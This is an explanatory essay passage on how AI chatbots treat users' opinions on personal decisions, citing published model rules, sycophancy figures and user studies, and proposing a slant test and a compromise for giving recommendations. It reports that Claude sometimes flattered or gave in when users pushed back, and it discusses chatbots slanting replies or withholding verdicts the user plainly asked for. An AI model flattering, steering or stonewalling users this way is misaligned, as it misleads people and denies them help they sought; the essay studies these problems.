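AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat people's opinions. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. On divisive political questions, it should by default keep its opinions to itself, as most professionals do with the public. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent for ChatGPT, included a rule against steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, and counted selective emphasis as steering.

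There is less evidence on whether the models comply. In Anthropic's own figures on sycophancy, Claude sometimes fell short of these aims, especially when users pushed back, though a later model did better. These figures cover flattery and giving in under pressure, but a reply can avoid both and still dwell on one side of a decision.

A rule against pursuing an agenda also doesn't cover unintended slant. A more useful test would measure how much a model writes about each side of many personal dilemmas, then retell each dilemma from the other person's point of view and see whether the balance changes. Developers could run this test before releasing a model, but they would still have to decide what counts as balance, since giving both sides equal space would make little sense if one partner were violent.

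### When the user wants an answer

A chatbot can most reliably avoid supplying a value by keeping its opinion to itself, but this can make it much less helpful. Suppose the woman has listed her reasons, slept on them and talked to her sister, and now asks the chatbot what it would do. If it replies that only she can decide, it tells her nothing new. She may also turn to a chatbot that gives verdicts more readily and is more likely to flatter her. A chatbot that refuses to say a partner's behaviour is wrong could seriously harm someone who is frightened of that partner.

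A chatbot that withholds its opinion still influences the user, because its questions direct her attention. Withholding an opinion may not help her think harder either, since people in the experiment by Park and colleagues gave more reasons when the chatbot added advice to its questions.

When a user is deciding whether to move to another city for a job, a reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to ask for her view first and then give a recommendation if she still wants one. It could say which of her stated aims the recommendation relies on and what would change it. If it recommends the job because she wants to be good at something difficult, she can check that reason against what she knows about herself. This extra step takes a minute or two, which is little time before a move but annoying when choosing a restaurant, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to undo.

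A user should also be able to get a verdict without answering questions first. Christman accepts that people can freely choose to be influenced, and half of the participants in the study by Reicherts and colleagues preferred direct recommendations. A chatbot that kept asking questions after she had plainly asked for a verdict would put its designers' idea of good reflection ahead of her wishes. But if she asks for verdicts every day for a year, she may lose the habit of forming her own view to compare them with. The chatbot could occasionally remind her that she can answer first, and still leave the choice to her.
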